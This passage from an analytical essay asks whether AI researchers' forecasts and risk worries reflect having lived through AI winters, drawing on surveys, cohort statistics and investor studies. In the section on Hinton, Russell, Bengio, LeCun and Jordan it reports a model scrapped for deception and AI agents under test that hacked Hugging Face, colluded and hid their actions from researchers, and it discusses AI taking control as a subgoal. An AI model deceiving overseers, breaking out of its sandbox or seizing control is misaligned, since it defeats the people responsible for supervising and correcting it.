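The survey data on region suggest that this connection is also fairly weak. Researchers with North American first degrees have consistently expected HLMI later than those with Asian degrees. Yet in the reanalysis of the 2022 survey, they also gave higher probabilities that it would turn out badly than people with degrees from Asia or Europe. If distrust of promises about AI automatically led to distrust of warnings, the group that expected HLMI later should have been less worried, though differences between groups needn't hold for the individuals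 within them.

### What language researchers expected

In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. They asked about artificial general intelligence, catastrophe and whether an "NLP winter" was coming. They defined such a winter as a fall of at least half from the peak in funding and job opportunities. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) covers the answers of 327 people who had recently published at least two papers at the field's main venues.

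Thirty-six percent of respondents agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 58% thought that understanding artificial general intelligence should be a significant priority for the field. Thirty percent expected an AI winter within 10 years, and 62% expected one within 30.

The respondents were more senior than those in most surveys. Faculty and senior managers made up 41%, and a fifth had published their first NLP research before 2009, the earliest in 1985. Michael and colleagues calculated how strongly each demographic characteristic was associated with each opinion and listed the ten strongest associations. These concern gender, country, employer and membership of an underrepresented minority, and none involves seniority.

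This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The last link on the list has a correlation of 0.19, so a slightly smaller one for seniority would have been left off. A correlation of that size can still reflect a noticeable difference. For instance, if 26% of faculty and senior managers thought a catastrophe plausible and 43% of everyone else did, the correlation would be about 0.17 and the overall figure would still be 36%. The list rules out a stark division between professors and students, but not a moderate one.

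The overall results reflect the views of younger researchers more than senior ones, because the senior group was small. Even if everyone who first published before 2009 expected an NLP winter within 30 years, about half of the remaining respondents would also have had to expect one for the total to reach 62%. Hardly any of those respondents could have worked through the collapse of the late 1980s, so people evidently don't need to have experienced a winter to expect one. They may have been thinking of something other than failed promises, though. Some respondents suggested that NLP might merge with the rest of AI, and Michael and colleagues raise the possibility that a few rich companies could monopolize progress.

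The same reasoning applies to claims about the technology. Only 17% agreed that scaling up existing methods would solve practically any important problem in NLP. Even if every respondent who had started before 2015 disagreed, no more than about 28% of the others could have agreed. So most of the researchers who entered during the boom did not accept this claim, at least in mid-2022, whereas the fourth link in the generational explanation requires newcomers to lack the veterans' distrust.

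The team also looked for groups of opinions that tended to occur together. Two of the groups involve distrust of the field's own work:

- **"Jaded Empiricism"** combines the view that most NLP research is of dubious scientific value with doubts about work on explaining how models behave. It went with having more than 20 publications, which makes it the nearest thing in the survey to a veteran's outlook. Neither catastrophe nor a coming winter is among its strongest associations.
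- **"Deep Learning Pessimism"** includes the same low opinion of most NLP research, but its members tended to think that a catastrophe *was* plausible and to doubt that the field's future impact would be good.

Each group explains only about 4 or 5% of the variation in answers, so neither describes many people well. But the second group is a counterexample to the idea that distrust of AI research leads people to dismiss its dangers.

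Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023) caution in the paper's later conference version that opinions may have changed since the survey, which predates ChatGPT.

The table sets out the results that bear on age or career length.

| Source | When people answered | Number of people | Measure of age or seniority | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | May–June 2016 | 352 | Years since starting a PhD | HLMI about 10% further away per standard deviation; could be chance |
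| Zhang and colleagues | Mainly September–October 2019 | 289 | Years since first degree | HLMI about 9% closer per standard deviation; could be chance |
| Gates | February–March 2022 | 97 | Age, estimated from first degree | No clear pattern in timelines; those rejecting the risk arguments perhaps slightly younger |
| Michael and colleagues | May–June 2022 | 327 | Job level and number of publications | No link with seniority among the ten strongest |
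| Reanalysis of the 2022 expert survey | June–August 2022 | Up to 738 | Five years of experience or less, against more | Junior researchers more worried |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 | Seniority | Little effect on the chance of an extremely bad outcome |

### The whole field changed its mind

Any differences between senior and junior researchers are small compared with how much the field's average answer has changed. In the 2016 survey, the combined forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061. That date was 2060 in the summer 2022 survey and 2047 in the October 2023 survey.

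The forecast waiting time fell by about a third, from 37 years to 24, in roughly fourteen months. At the rate suggested by the 2016 coefficient, a gap that large would require a difference of about 40 years in seniority. The expected date for the full automation of all jobs moved even further, from 2164 to 2116.

This is a period effect, since the pool of respondents was similar in both years and nobody's generation changed in between. Grace and colleagues mention several events that might have mattered, including the release of ChatGPT and two widely publicized open letters about AI safety. The shift shows that timelines respond quickly to events, at least in a mostly young field. The combined forecast doesn't separate veterans from everyone else, so it doesn't show whether their timelines moved as far. Zhang and colleagues recontacted some of the 2016 respondents, but they did so in 2019,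 before the shift.

Researchers came to expect HLMI much sooner, but on average they became slightly less worried about what it would do. The median chance respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. Between the last two surveys, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving such an outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%.

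Even so, the share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023. Over the same period, the share who rated Russell's argument about machines that do what people ask for instead of what they want as a more than moderately important problem rose from 39% to 54%. Shorter timelines can't explain most of the rise in support for safety research, because most of it had happened by 2022, when the expected date of HLMI had moved by only a year.

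## Can a winter generation be told apart from older people in general?

The surveys included so few winter-era researchers that they could easily have missed an effect of the winters. Even if older researchers had turned out to be more skeptical, the surveys couldn't have shown whether the cause was the winters or age itself.

### Why entry date and age get mixed up

A single survey can't separate a cohort effect from an age effect. That would require comparing researchers who have equally long careers but entered the field in different years, and in a single survey, everyone with the same career length entered in the same year.

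A second survey, ten years later, can compare people who entered in 1996 with the 1986 entrants from the first survey, when their careers were equally long. But opinion across the whole field may also have changed in those ten years. The table gives invented average scores for hype aversion, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Entered the field | Career length in 2016 | Score in 2016 | Career length in 2026 | Score in 2026 |
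|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 30 years | 50 | 40 years | 60 |
| 1996 | 20 years | 40 | 30 years | 50 |
| 2006 | 10 years | 30 | 20 years | 40 |

At least two explanations fit all six scores exactly. In the age explanation, everyone starts with a distrust score of 20 and gains one point with each year of work, and the winters make no difference. In the cohort explanation, people are permanently one point more distrustful for each year earlier they entered the field, and a decade of exaggerated press releases then adds ten points to everyone's score.

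Let *a* be the points that each extra year of career adds, *c* the points that each later year of entry adds, and *p* the points that each calendar year adds for everyone. Entry year is survey year minus career length, so the scores determine only two quantities: *a* − *c*, the difference per year of career within one survey, and *p* + *c*, the change per year between surveys for people at the same career length. The age story has *a* = 1 and *c* = *p* = 0. The cohort story has *a* = 0, *c* = −1 and *p* = 1. In both, *a* − *c* = 1 and *p* + *c* = 0. According to *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* (2023), adding any amount to the age and cohort slopes and subtracting it from the period slope leaves the fit unchanged, so infinitely many stories fit equally well.

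Statisticians usually get a single answer by adding an assumption. *Methodological insights in Bayesian Age-Period-Cohort analysis* (2025), a study of the fall in Puerto Rico's birth rate, describes one such assumption, that two neighbouring groups do not differ. In the invented table, assuming that 10-year and 20-year careers have the same effect on distrust leads to the cohort story, while assuming that the 1996 and 2006 entrants are alike leads to the age story. The paper advises choosing such assumptions on theoretical grounds, but in this case people disagree about the theory.

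The problem affects only straight-line trends. *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models* (2019) notes that analysts can estimate bends and jumps without extra assumptions. This could help, because the simplest version of the generational explanation predicts a jump between people who entered the field before about 1990 and those who entered later. That jump would move with the same people, appearing at 26 years into a career in a 2016 survey and at 36 years in a 2026 survey. A jump caused by age, such as by approaching retirement, would stay at the same career length.

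The jump would be hard to see, though, if veterans passed their distrust on to the students of the 1990s. Distrust would then fade gradually with each entry year, in nearly a straight line, which is the one pattern that age could also produce.

*The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations* (2019) raises a more basic objection to the usual method, which treats a cohort effect as a separate force to add to age and period. It argues that a generation becomes distinctive because the same event affects people of different ages differently. This fits the late 1980s, when the bust hurt students more than it hurt tenured professors. It also suggests that "winter-era researchers" is too broad a category for a statistical test, because the category combines people who went through the bust as students, as junior staff and as department heads.

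### Too few veterans to measure

Half the respondents in the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues had careers of six years or less, so they started in about 2010 or later. The paper doesn't report how many started before 1990, but the average career length of 8.6 years allows a rough estimate. If the number of respondents falls by a constant proportion with each extra year of career, that average implies a median of six years, which matches the reported figure. The same curve puts about 5% of respondents, or 17 of 352, at 26 years or more, though the true number could easily be ten.

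Other samples are no better at separating the two groups. None of the 81 Vael Gates interviewees with a recorded PhD start date had begun before about 1993. Many of the language researchers Michael and colleagues surveyed were faculty members or senior managers, but someone who first published in 2010 could be either by 2022.

A power calculation gives the smallest effect that a survey can reliably detect. Suppose 10 of 350 respondents are winter-era researchers, and the survey compares their average expected wait for HLMI with everyone else's. The 2019 regression had a standard error of 0.077 for 289 people, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.3 (0.077 × √289) in the logarithm of the wait. A person one standard deviation above the average therefore expects to wait nearly four times as long as an average respondent.

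The standard error of the difference between the two groups is then

1.3 × √(1/10 + 1/340) ≈ 0.42.

A survey has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference when the true difference is about 2.8 standard errors. Here that is 1.17 on a natural-log scale, so the veterans would have to expect a wait about three times as long as everyone else's (*e*^1.17 ≈ 3.2). If other researchers typically expected to wait 40 years, the veterans would have to expect nearly 130. If the veterans expected 80, the survey would miss the difference about six times in ten. Surveying 17 veterans instead of ten would only lower the ratio needed for an 80% chance of detection to about 2.5.

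Fitting a line through everyone's seniority, as Grace and colleagues did, doesn't avoid this problem. If the ten veterans were about three standard deviations more senior than average and expected to wait twice as long as everyone else, and seniority otherwise made no difference, the seniority coefficient would be about 0.06. That is less than half the standard error in the 2016 regression, so the published result would look much the same with or without the veterans' longer timelines.

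The October 2023 survey is more informative because it had 2,778 respondents. If 3% of them were winter-era researchers, as in this example, that makes about 80 people, enough to detect an expected wait about one and a half times as long. But the survey's finding that seniority had little effect on the expected chance of disaster comes from respondents at all career stages, and nobody has published a separate figure for those who entered the field before 1990.

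### Asking the same people twice

Surveying the same people again removes the cohort problem, because the year each person entered the field stays the same. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 respondents to the 2016 survey. Of the 84 who replied, 49 gave HLMI forecasts that the team could match to their earlier ones. Their combined date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076.

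The change wasn't statistically significant overall. It was significant among people who estimated the chance of HLMI by given years (p = 0.03), but not among people who estimated the year for a given chance (p = 0.86). With two tests, a single result at 0.03 is weak evidence.

Even if the change was real, aging probably didn't cause it. The expected wait rose about 24%, from 46 years to 57, in just over three years, while the 2016 seniority coefficient, taken at face value, would predict a rise of about 4%. Opinion across the field could have changed instead, although researchers newly contacted in 2019 gave almost the same date as the 2016 sample, 2060 rather than 2058. But the new group had an easier definition of HLMI, while the panel answered the original question, so the definition could have hidden a general rise in doubt.

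The panel is too small to show how veterans' views changed. If they made up 3% of it, it included only one or two. Zhang and colleagues recommend following larger groups for longer. Surveying the 2016 respondents again now, after forecasts shortened sharply in 2023, would show whether the more senior ones changed their minds as much as the rest. That would be a good test of whether their doubts are a fixed habit.

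### What crashes did to investors

Economists have much better data on whether living through bad times has lasting effects on people. In *Depression Babies*, Malmendier and Nagel tested the common belief that people who lived through the Great Depression avoided stocks for the rest of their lives. Using American household surveys from 1964 to 2007, they calculated a weighted average of stock market returns since each household head's birth. They then compared this average with four measures of risk-taking, including whether the household owned stocks and how much of its savings it put into them.

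This approach avoids the identification problem because markets rose and fell several times. In the 1960s older people remembered the Depression, while the young had known mostly good returns. By the early 1980s the young had known mostly poor returns, while older people also remembered better decades. The gap in stock ownership between old and young changed along with the gap in their experiences. Ageing alone can't explain this, since it should affect each generation the same way. The study also controlled for age, year, income and wealth.

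Households that had experienced higher stock returns took more risk with stocks. The published version of *Depression Babies* also reports that people who had experienced low returns were more pessimistic about future returns. This link between experience and expectations supports the idea that a funding collapse could change researchers' forecasts for decades.

The effect of an experience also fades with time, which counts somewhat against the generational explanation. Malmendier and Nagel estimate that the crash of 2008 made up 6.7% of the experience of someone who was 30 in 2009. That share would fall to 3.8% at 40 and 1.7% at 60, about a quarter of what it was at first. A researcher who was 30 when expert systems failed in 1988 turned 68 in 2026 and has since lived through more than a decade of rapid progress. If researchers learn as investors do, that recent progress should weigh more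 heavily than the bust.

The effect was also narrow, since poor returns on either stocks or bonds kept people out of that asset but not the other. By analogy, someone who lost money on expert systems might distrust companies selling AI software but not warnings about catastrophe. The transfer link in the causal chain requires the distrust to extend to those warnings.

The analogy has limits. Malmendier and Nagel had four decades of data with many rises and falls, while AI has had one or two winters. They also couldn't separate a dislike of risk from a belief that returns would be low. The distinction matters for AI because a scientist who lost a grant might avoid making bold claims without thinking them false. Researchers can also examine a new system themselves, whereas most households can do little to assess next year's stock market.

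*About depression babies and red diaper babies* (Cordes and Dierkes, 2017) comes closer to the comparison needed for AI researchers. It found that economic growth over a person's lifetime predicted stock ownership among people raised in West Germany, but not among people raised in communist East Germany, who had lived in a market economy only since reunification. So two Germans of the same age could respond differently to the same economic history, depending on the system they grew up in. East and West Germans differ in other ways too, so the result doesn't prove that early exposure to markets was the cause. But it gives reason to doubt that a national boom or bust affects everyone of a certain age in the same way.

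### Do older scientists resist new ideas?

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth gains acceptance because its opponents die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. If Planck was right, older AI researchers would doubt new claims about AI even if the field had never had a winter.

Historians have tested this on theories that were eventually accepted. David Hull and colleagues (1978) studied how British scientists received Darwin's theory of evolution after 1859. Most of those who eventually accepted it had done so by 1869, and among them age made no difference to how quickly they accepted it. The few who still held out after 1869 were almost ten years older on average than those who had accepted it. The last opponents therefore tended to be old, as Planck's remark suggests, even though most older scientists did not oppose the theory.

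Peter Messeri found a more surprising pattern in the history of plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's crust consists of large moving plates. He followed the publications of 96 North American earth scientists through the 1960s and early 1970s. Those who adopted the idea of moving continents by 1963, when most of their colleagues still rejected it, were on average 19 years further into their careers than those who had not. The gap began to close in 1966, as new evidence persuaded the field, and then reversed, with younger scientists quicker to convert. Messeri's explanation is that supporting an unpopular theory can damage a career, and established scientists are better able to take that risk.

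In AI, the relation between age and belief could therefore change direction as an idea becomes respectable. When warnings about superhuman machines were unpopular, senior researchers with secure jobs would have been the best placed to endorse them. Once the warnings became common, younger researchers could have endorsed them with little risk to their careers, and might have become the more worried group. A survey taken at one moment would then reflect how acceptable the idea was that year more than how any generation thinks.

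Both histories concern theories that turned out to be right, at least in outline, so they can't show whether older scientists are also better at rejecting wrong theories. A forecast about HLMI may be right or wrong. Geologists could also test plate tectonics against measurements of the sea floor, but nobody can yet examine a superhuman machine to test a claim about how it would behave.

Older scientists can affect a field even if they are no more stubborn than anyone else. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, at a median age of 61. They compared the 3,076 small subfields where these scientists had worked with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists had survived. Relative to the comparison subfields, publications by the scientist's former collaborators fell by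 20.7% after a death, and publications by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The newcomers mostly came from other fields, drew on different earlier research and wrote a disproportionate share of the papers that others later cited heavily.

Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge the stars, not because the stars controlled grants or journals. If eminent AI researchers had a similar influence after the winters, they could have discouraged people of all ages from working on human-level AI. Surveys that compare old with young would miss this effect, because it would have changed which questions the whole field studied.

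But the study measures who publishes, not what researchers believe. Azoulay and colleagues also note that earlier tests gave little support to the idea that established scientists are slower to accept revolutionary theories, and they warn against applying their results to fields organized differently from the life sciences. AI since 2012 may well be such a field, because companies pay for much of the research and a professor's disapproval does little to deter a newcomer who has a job offer from one of them.

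Some evidence for an ordinary age effect comes from biomedicine, which had no AI winter. Mikko Packalen and Jay Bhattacharya's study of biomedical papers, as reported by Diverse: Issues In Higher Education, traced when new terms first appeared and how long the scientists using them had been active. It found that scientists early in their careers were more likely to try newer ideas. Working with a new idea is different from believing a sweeping forecast, and AI veterans often work on new methods while doubting the claims made for them. Still, if biomedical scientists become more cautious over their careers without a funding collapse, a similar gap in AI would not need a winter to explain it.

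### The study that would decide it

A decisive study would compare researchers of the same age, in the same year, whose countries or subfields fared differently. Comparing people of the same age rules out an age effect, and surveying them in the same year rules out a period effect. Suitable groups exist among people who started PhDs in the 1980s. Some worked on expert systems in the United States and saw their market collapse. Others of the same age worked on statistical speech recognition at IBM, which kept paying for it, or in South Korea, where AI funding was growing.

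Americans and Koreans may differ for reasons unrelated to the winters, so the study would also need younger researchers from both countries. Suppose American veterans score 60 for hype aversion and Korean veterans 45, while researchers who started after 2012 score 40 and 35. The gap is 15 points among veterans and 5 among the younger researchers. The 10-point difference between these gaps would estimate the winter's effect, provided the gap would otherwise have been the same in both generations. If American veterans had passed some of their distrust on to their students, the true effect would be larger than 10 points.

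People also choose their subfields, and a cautious student may have preferred speech recognition to expert systems. A comparison within one subfield would reduce this problem. Someone who finished a PhD on expert systems in 1985 entered a booming job market, while someone who finished in 1991 looked for work after the crash. The two are only about six years apart in age and chose the same topic while it was still fashionable. If losing opportunities causes distrust, the 1991 graduate should be more distrustful despite being younger, whereas a simple age effect would make the 1985 graduate more distrustful.

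The study should measure exposure from grant and employment records, not people's recollections. It should ask separately when HLMI will arrive, whether it will arrive at all, and how dangerous it would be if it did. It should find people through old lists of doctoral theses instead of recent conference papers, so it includes those who left AI after the crash.

The main obstacle would be sample size. If timelines varied as much as they did in the 2019 survey, a comparison of four groups would need about 110 people in each to detect a doubling of the expected wait, and about 320 in each to detect a 50% increase. South Korea may not have had that many AI researchers in the 1980s, so the study might have to combine several countries and subfields that escaped the bust. It would also have to start soon, since someone who began a PhD at 23 in 1980 turned 69 in 2026.

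## Why did some winter veterans become alarmed, and did the boom shape younger researchers in the same way?

Nobody has run a study that could separate the effect of living through an AI winter from the effect of age. A cruder check is whether researchers of similar age and with similar experiences now agree about AI's risks. Five of the best-known don't, although several of them trained or worked together.

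| Researcher | Began research | Experience of the downturns | View in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 1972, Edinburgh | Was a PhD student there when Lighthill's report came out, and worked on neural networks when few experts believed in them | Superhuman AI may take control from people |
| Stuart Russell | 1982, Stanford | Trained during the expert systems boom and was a professor at Berkeley before it collapsed | The usual way of giving machines goals is unsafe |
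| Yann LeCun | Early 1980s, Paris | Worked on neural networks before their revival, then at Bell Labs while they were out of fashion | AI will not wipe out humanity |
| Michael I. Jordan | Early 1980s, San Diego | Trained in the group that revived neural networks, then moved toward statistics | Superintelligence is science fiction |
| Yoshua Bengio | 1986, Montreal | Arrived with the revival, then spent two decades on an unfashionable method | Humanity is losing control of AI |

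LeCun spent a year in Hinton's group in Toronto after his PhD. Bengio worked under Jordan at MIT and then alongside LeCun at Bell Labs. Hinton probably had the hardest start of the five, since British funding for AI was shrinking while he was a student, and he moved to California after struggling to find a post in Britain. Those years don't seem to have taught him to dismiss sweeping claims about AI, since he now makes them himself.

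These five are prominent partly because of their opinions, so the three-to-two split doesn't show how common each opinion is among veterans. But it does show that people with similar experiences can reach either view.

### Why Hinton, Russell and Bengio are worried

Hinton is alarmed mainly because an AI might adopt control as a subgoal, an aim it works out for itself on the way to the goal people gave it. In an interview described by Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, he imagines an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent one might decide that the best method is to get rid of people. A smarter one would realize that nobody meant this, but Hinton thinks a system much smarter than its users would often take control anyway, "because that's the way to get stuff done". In October 2026 Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling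 for a global body to contain AI, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*.

Russell has taught at Berkeley for 40 years and in that time has gone from technology optimist to "admonisher", as Bomke (2026) puts it in *It's time to get rid of the CEO*. He objects to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify an objective, such as winning at chess or getting to the airport, and the machine works out how to achieve it. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a recent interview, he thinks this model worked in laboratories because a robot that can only roll around a building can't do much harm with a badly worded order. A machine that acts in the wider world can, he says, and its owners may end up like King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't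 eat. Russell was commenting on OpenAI's decision to scrap a model after tests showed that it was deceptive, and he told The Information, in *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, "I think it's about time."

This worry doesn't depend on believing that such machines are close. In an older interview with the NZ Herald, Russell talked about the next 70 or 80 years and admitted that he was probably wrong about the date. He can therefore distrust the field's forecasts and be just as worried about the danger.

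Bengio has left the fullest record of changing his mind. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), he wrote that for most of his career he hadn't thought about the harm his research could do, because its results "seemed so far from human capabilities". He read Russell's *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019 and understood the argument that a superhuman machine might escape control. The argument changed little for him, because he thought human-level AI was "decades to centuries away" and that current research would do a great deal of good in the meantime.

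When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, its command of language had impressed him more than its mistakes. Then GPT-4 reasoned noticeably better, and he suspected that its makers had mostly added computing power and data. Bengio had spent more than two years on a method that might close the remaining gap in reasoning, so he concluded that his estimate was badly wrong and changed it to 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. He read more about AI safety only after that, and concluded that nobody knew how to make such a system controllable.

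The order of these steps supports the shared-premise argument. Russell's book gave Bengio a reason to think superhuman AI would be dangerous, but he did not act on it until he also thought such AI might arrive soon. Hinton changed his estimate at about the same time. He told the *New York Times* in May 2023 that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so.

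Bengio's account doesn't mention the AI winters or broken promises. He attributes his earlier lack of concern to the weakness of the systems in his own laboratory and to a wish to see his life's work as good, and both could affect someone who joined the field in 2015. His search for ChatGPT's failures does look like hype aversion, but it didn't last long. His account is more reliable than a veteran's memory of the 1980s because he wrote it within months of changing his mind, although he was already campaigning for caution when he wrote it.

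Bengio's level of worry has continued to change. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that he had become more optimistic and described his plan for a safer AI model that has no agenda and only makes honest predictions. By September, in *AI Is at a Turning Point*, Bengio (2026) was calling recent security incidents a "real-world preview" of losing control.

### Why LeCun and Jordan are not

The best known of these incidents happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hinton emphasizes that the agents worked together and hid what they had done from the researchers. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun said that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that OpenAI had put them in badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant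 to contain them. Jordan also blamed bad engineering. He said in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026) that chemical engineers would never let explosions happen just to see how badly things could go wrong.

Like LeCun, Hinton thinks that current systems mainly pursue whatever goal people give them, and this is what frightens him. They disagree about whether engineers will manage to contain much more capable systems. LeCun calls the incidents "totally preventable", and he said at an event in Seoul that developing AI is safer than building jets if proper safety standards are in place, the South Korean outlet iNews24 (2026) reported. A researcher with a settled distrust of sweeping promises about technology would be unlikely to make this one.

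In Seoul, LeCun also argued that AI will improve gradually in many areas, so no all-powerful machine can suddenly appear. Russell expects gradual progress too but draws the opposite conclusion. He told the NZ Herald that separate advances all end up "in the same soup", so people can get close to general intelligence even if hardly anyone is working on it directly.

Jordan finds no step of Hinton's argument about copying credible. In Jordan's summary, Hinton thinks that researchers have worked out how the brain learns and can reproduce it in silicon, and that many copies pooling what they learn would become superintelligent. But Bengio's version of the argument doesn't require anyone to understand the brain. Computers can pass on what they have learned exactly and very fast, whereas human speech carries about 39 bits per second. So a machine that learned only as well as a person would soon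 surpass people, because its copies could share everything they learned. A skeptic can still doubt how far it would surpass them.

Neither LeCun nor Jordan cites the winters in these interviews. Both distrust the company leaders who warn about AI, but for conflicting reasons. Jordan thinks the leaders want attention and a ready excuse to give shareholders when they miss their targets. LeCun thinks the warnings damage the industry and calls them "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

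The disagreement has also continued despite extensive discussion among researchers who know each other's arguments and much of each other's history. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio mentioned many debates with "my friend Yann LeCun".

### The lesson of a dismissed idea

A defender of the generational explanation could say that neural network researchers might have learned to distrust expert consensus instead of ambition, because their method succeeded after experts had dismissed it. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that in the 2010s the surprises in AI were suddenly "coming on the upside". On this account, Hinton and Bengio could believe in superhuman machines, and worry about them, because they had already seen experts be wrong about neural networks.

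But this lesson fits LeCun equally well. He thinks much of the industry is wrong to rely on large language models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* that he warned of a "big bubble explosion" while raising $1 billion for his own venture. He is ambitious and has very little respect for consensus, yet he isn't afraid of what AI will do. Distrust of consensus therefore doesn't explain why Hinton is alarmed and LeCun is not.

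A case supports a theory only if the theory made that case more likely than its rivals did. Suppose the original explanation says that 80% of veterans will be unworried, while a rival says that the winters made no difference and veterans are evenly split. If someone picked five veterans at random and three turned out to be alarmed, the original explanation would have given that result a probability of about 5% and the rival about 31%. The result would count against the original explanation. Now suppose its defenders add the lesson about consensus and say that neural network veterans could go either way, with equal probability. For those veterans, the new explanation predicts exactly what the rival does, so no number of cases could favor one over the other. The addition saves the explanation from Hinton and Bengio, but only by making it compatible with anything they might have said. (The five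 people in the table aren't a random sample, so the calculation is only an illustration.)

The consensus has also changed. Jordan complains that alarm about AI became the dominant view within a few weeks in 2026. If Hinton were alarmed because he distrusts majority opinion, his alarm should have faded as others came to share it.

A more specific, testable version is that the success of neural networks may have taught these researchers to expect a lot from machines that learn from data. If so, they should expect HLMI sooner than expert systems veterans of the same age, whatever they think about the danger. Bengio writes that recent decades have supported his hypothesis that a few simple principles can explain intelligence. But in 2022, ten years after the breakthrough in image recognition, both he and Hinton still thought human-level AI was decades away. The success of their once-dismissed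 idea hadn't been enough to shorten their timelines. ChatGPT and GPT-4 did shorten them, and Bengio wrote in 2024 that these systems had surprised most AI researchers.

### Skeptics who never saw a winter

Some younger researchers also doubt claims about advanced AI, which weakens the contrast between generations. Arvind Narayanan finished a PhD in 2009, and Sayash Kapoor was still working on one at Princeton when they published *AI as Normal Technology* in 2025. They argue that AI will change the world about as fast as earlier general-purpose technologies did. Their main comparison is with electricity, which took decades to make factories more productive because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work around electric motors. They expect AI to spread only as fast as organizations and laws can adapt, even if the models improve quickly. They also distinguish intelligence from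 power, and think people can limit how much power they give to a very capable system.

This argument draws on the history of technology in general rather than the history of AI funding. Factories were slow to adopt electric motors even though the electrical industry hadn't collapsed.

Timnit Gebru, who finished a PhD in computer vision at Stanford in 2017, objects on political grounds. In a 2024 paper, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the pursuit of artificial general intelligence to a group of ideologies with roots in eugenics, and argue that talk of extinction distracts from people whom AI companies are harming now. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist in the middle group who finished a PhD in 1993, makes a similar complaint about distraction. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Marcus accepts that AI carries many real risks but thinks that "absurd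 end-of-the-world fantasies" have made matters worse.

Skeptics of any age could give most of these reasons. Jordan, at 70, also treats AI as an economic and social phenomenon and complains that science fiction has taken over the discussion. The winters could reasonably be one of several causes of skepticism, but then they can explain only the extra skepticism among veterans, and the surveys have found little sign of any.

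### The symmetry principle

Jordan has a generational explanation for why some researchers are alarmed. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 26-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could wipe out humanity. Asked about young researchers' fears, Jordan described many of the young people at AI companies as naive 25-year-olds who have never worked where "real products are developed for real people, with discipline". He attributes their alarm to inexperience, much as some people attribute the skeptics' doubts to long experience. People who offer either explanation use biography to account for the other side's beliefs but not their own.

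In *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), the sociologist David Bloor proposed a symmetry principle, under which investigators should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of causes. Historians had often explained false scientific beliefs by causes such as social pressure or personal interest, and true ones simply by the evidence. Under Bloor's principle, investigators who ask how money and reputation led some scientists to reject a theory should also ask how money and reputation led others to accept it, even if the theory turned out to be right.

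The philosopher Larry Laudan objected that reasoning from evidence is a different process from loyalty to a patron, for example, so well-founded beliefs may need a different kind of explanation. But Bloor had allowed for non-social causes, and evidence can be one of them. The principle only rules out deciding who is right first and then looking for embarrassing causes for the other side's beliefs. It doesn't imply that both sides are equally right.

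For AI, this means that newcomers' confidence and veterans' alarm need explaining as much as veterans' doubt does. Bengio applies this to himself when he writes that cognitive biases are probably still affecting his thinking. Marcus rejects the prediction of extinction but also gives Coxon a fair hearing. He points out that Coxon had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI, and he separates what Coxon could know, such as what colleagues believed, from speculation. Jordan's remarks about the age of lab employees don't help anyone decide which of Coxon's claims were true.

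### Did the boom teach too much trust?

If living through a collapse makes people distrustful, living through years of growth may make them too trusting. The households that Malmendier and Nagel studied took more risk after good returns and less after bad ones. *Inexperienced Investors and Bubbles* (2009), by Robin Greenwood and Nagel, studied American mutual fund managers during the dot-com bubble, using age as a measure of experience. Around the peak, younger managers held a larger share of their funds in technology stocks than older managers did, relative to what was usual for funds of the same style. Younger managers also bought more technology stocks after those stocks had done well, while older managers did not.

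This is surprising because young managers usually have good reason to be cautious. Earlier research by Judith Chevalier and Glenn Ellison found that they are more likely than older managers to lose their jobs after poor results, and tend to hold more conventional portfolios.

The finding supports the idea that people who have seen only a boom trust it too much, but it applies only partly to AI research. The younger managers cut their holdings when technology stocks fell, so they seem to have been following recent returns rather than acting on a lasting belief. By analogy, researchers who entered AI after 2012 would lose their confidence soon after progress slowed, whereas the generational explanation assumes that veterans keep their distrust for decades.

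Greenwood and Nagel also studied a boom that ended in a crash, which is why the younger managers look foolish. Young managers who bought just as eagerly into an industry that kept growing would look perceptive. Enthusiasm can also raise a share price for a while, because the price depends on what other investors will pay, but it can't make a program prove a theorem.

The closest evidence from AI is a question in the 2016 survey about whether progress had been faster in the first or second half of the respondent's career. Grace and colleagues report that 67% chose the second half and 10% the first. A typical respondent had worked in the field for six years and so was comparing 2010–2013 with 2013–2016, roughly the years before and after the image-recognition breakthrough took hold.

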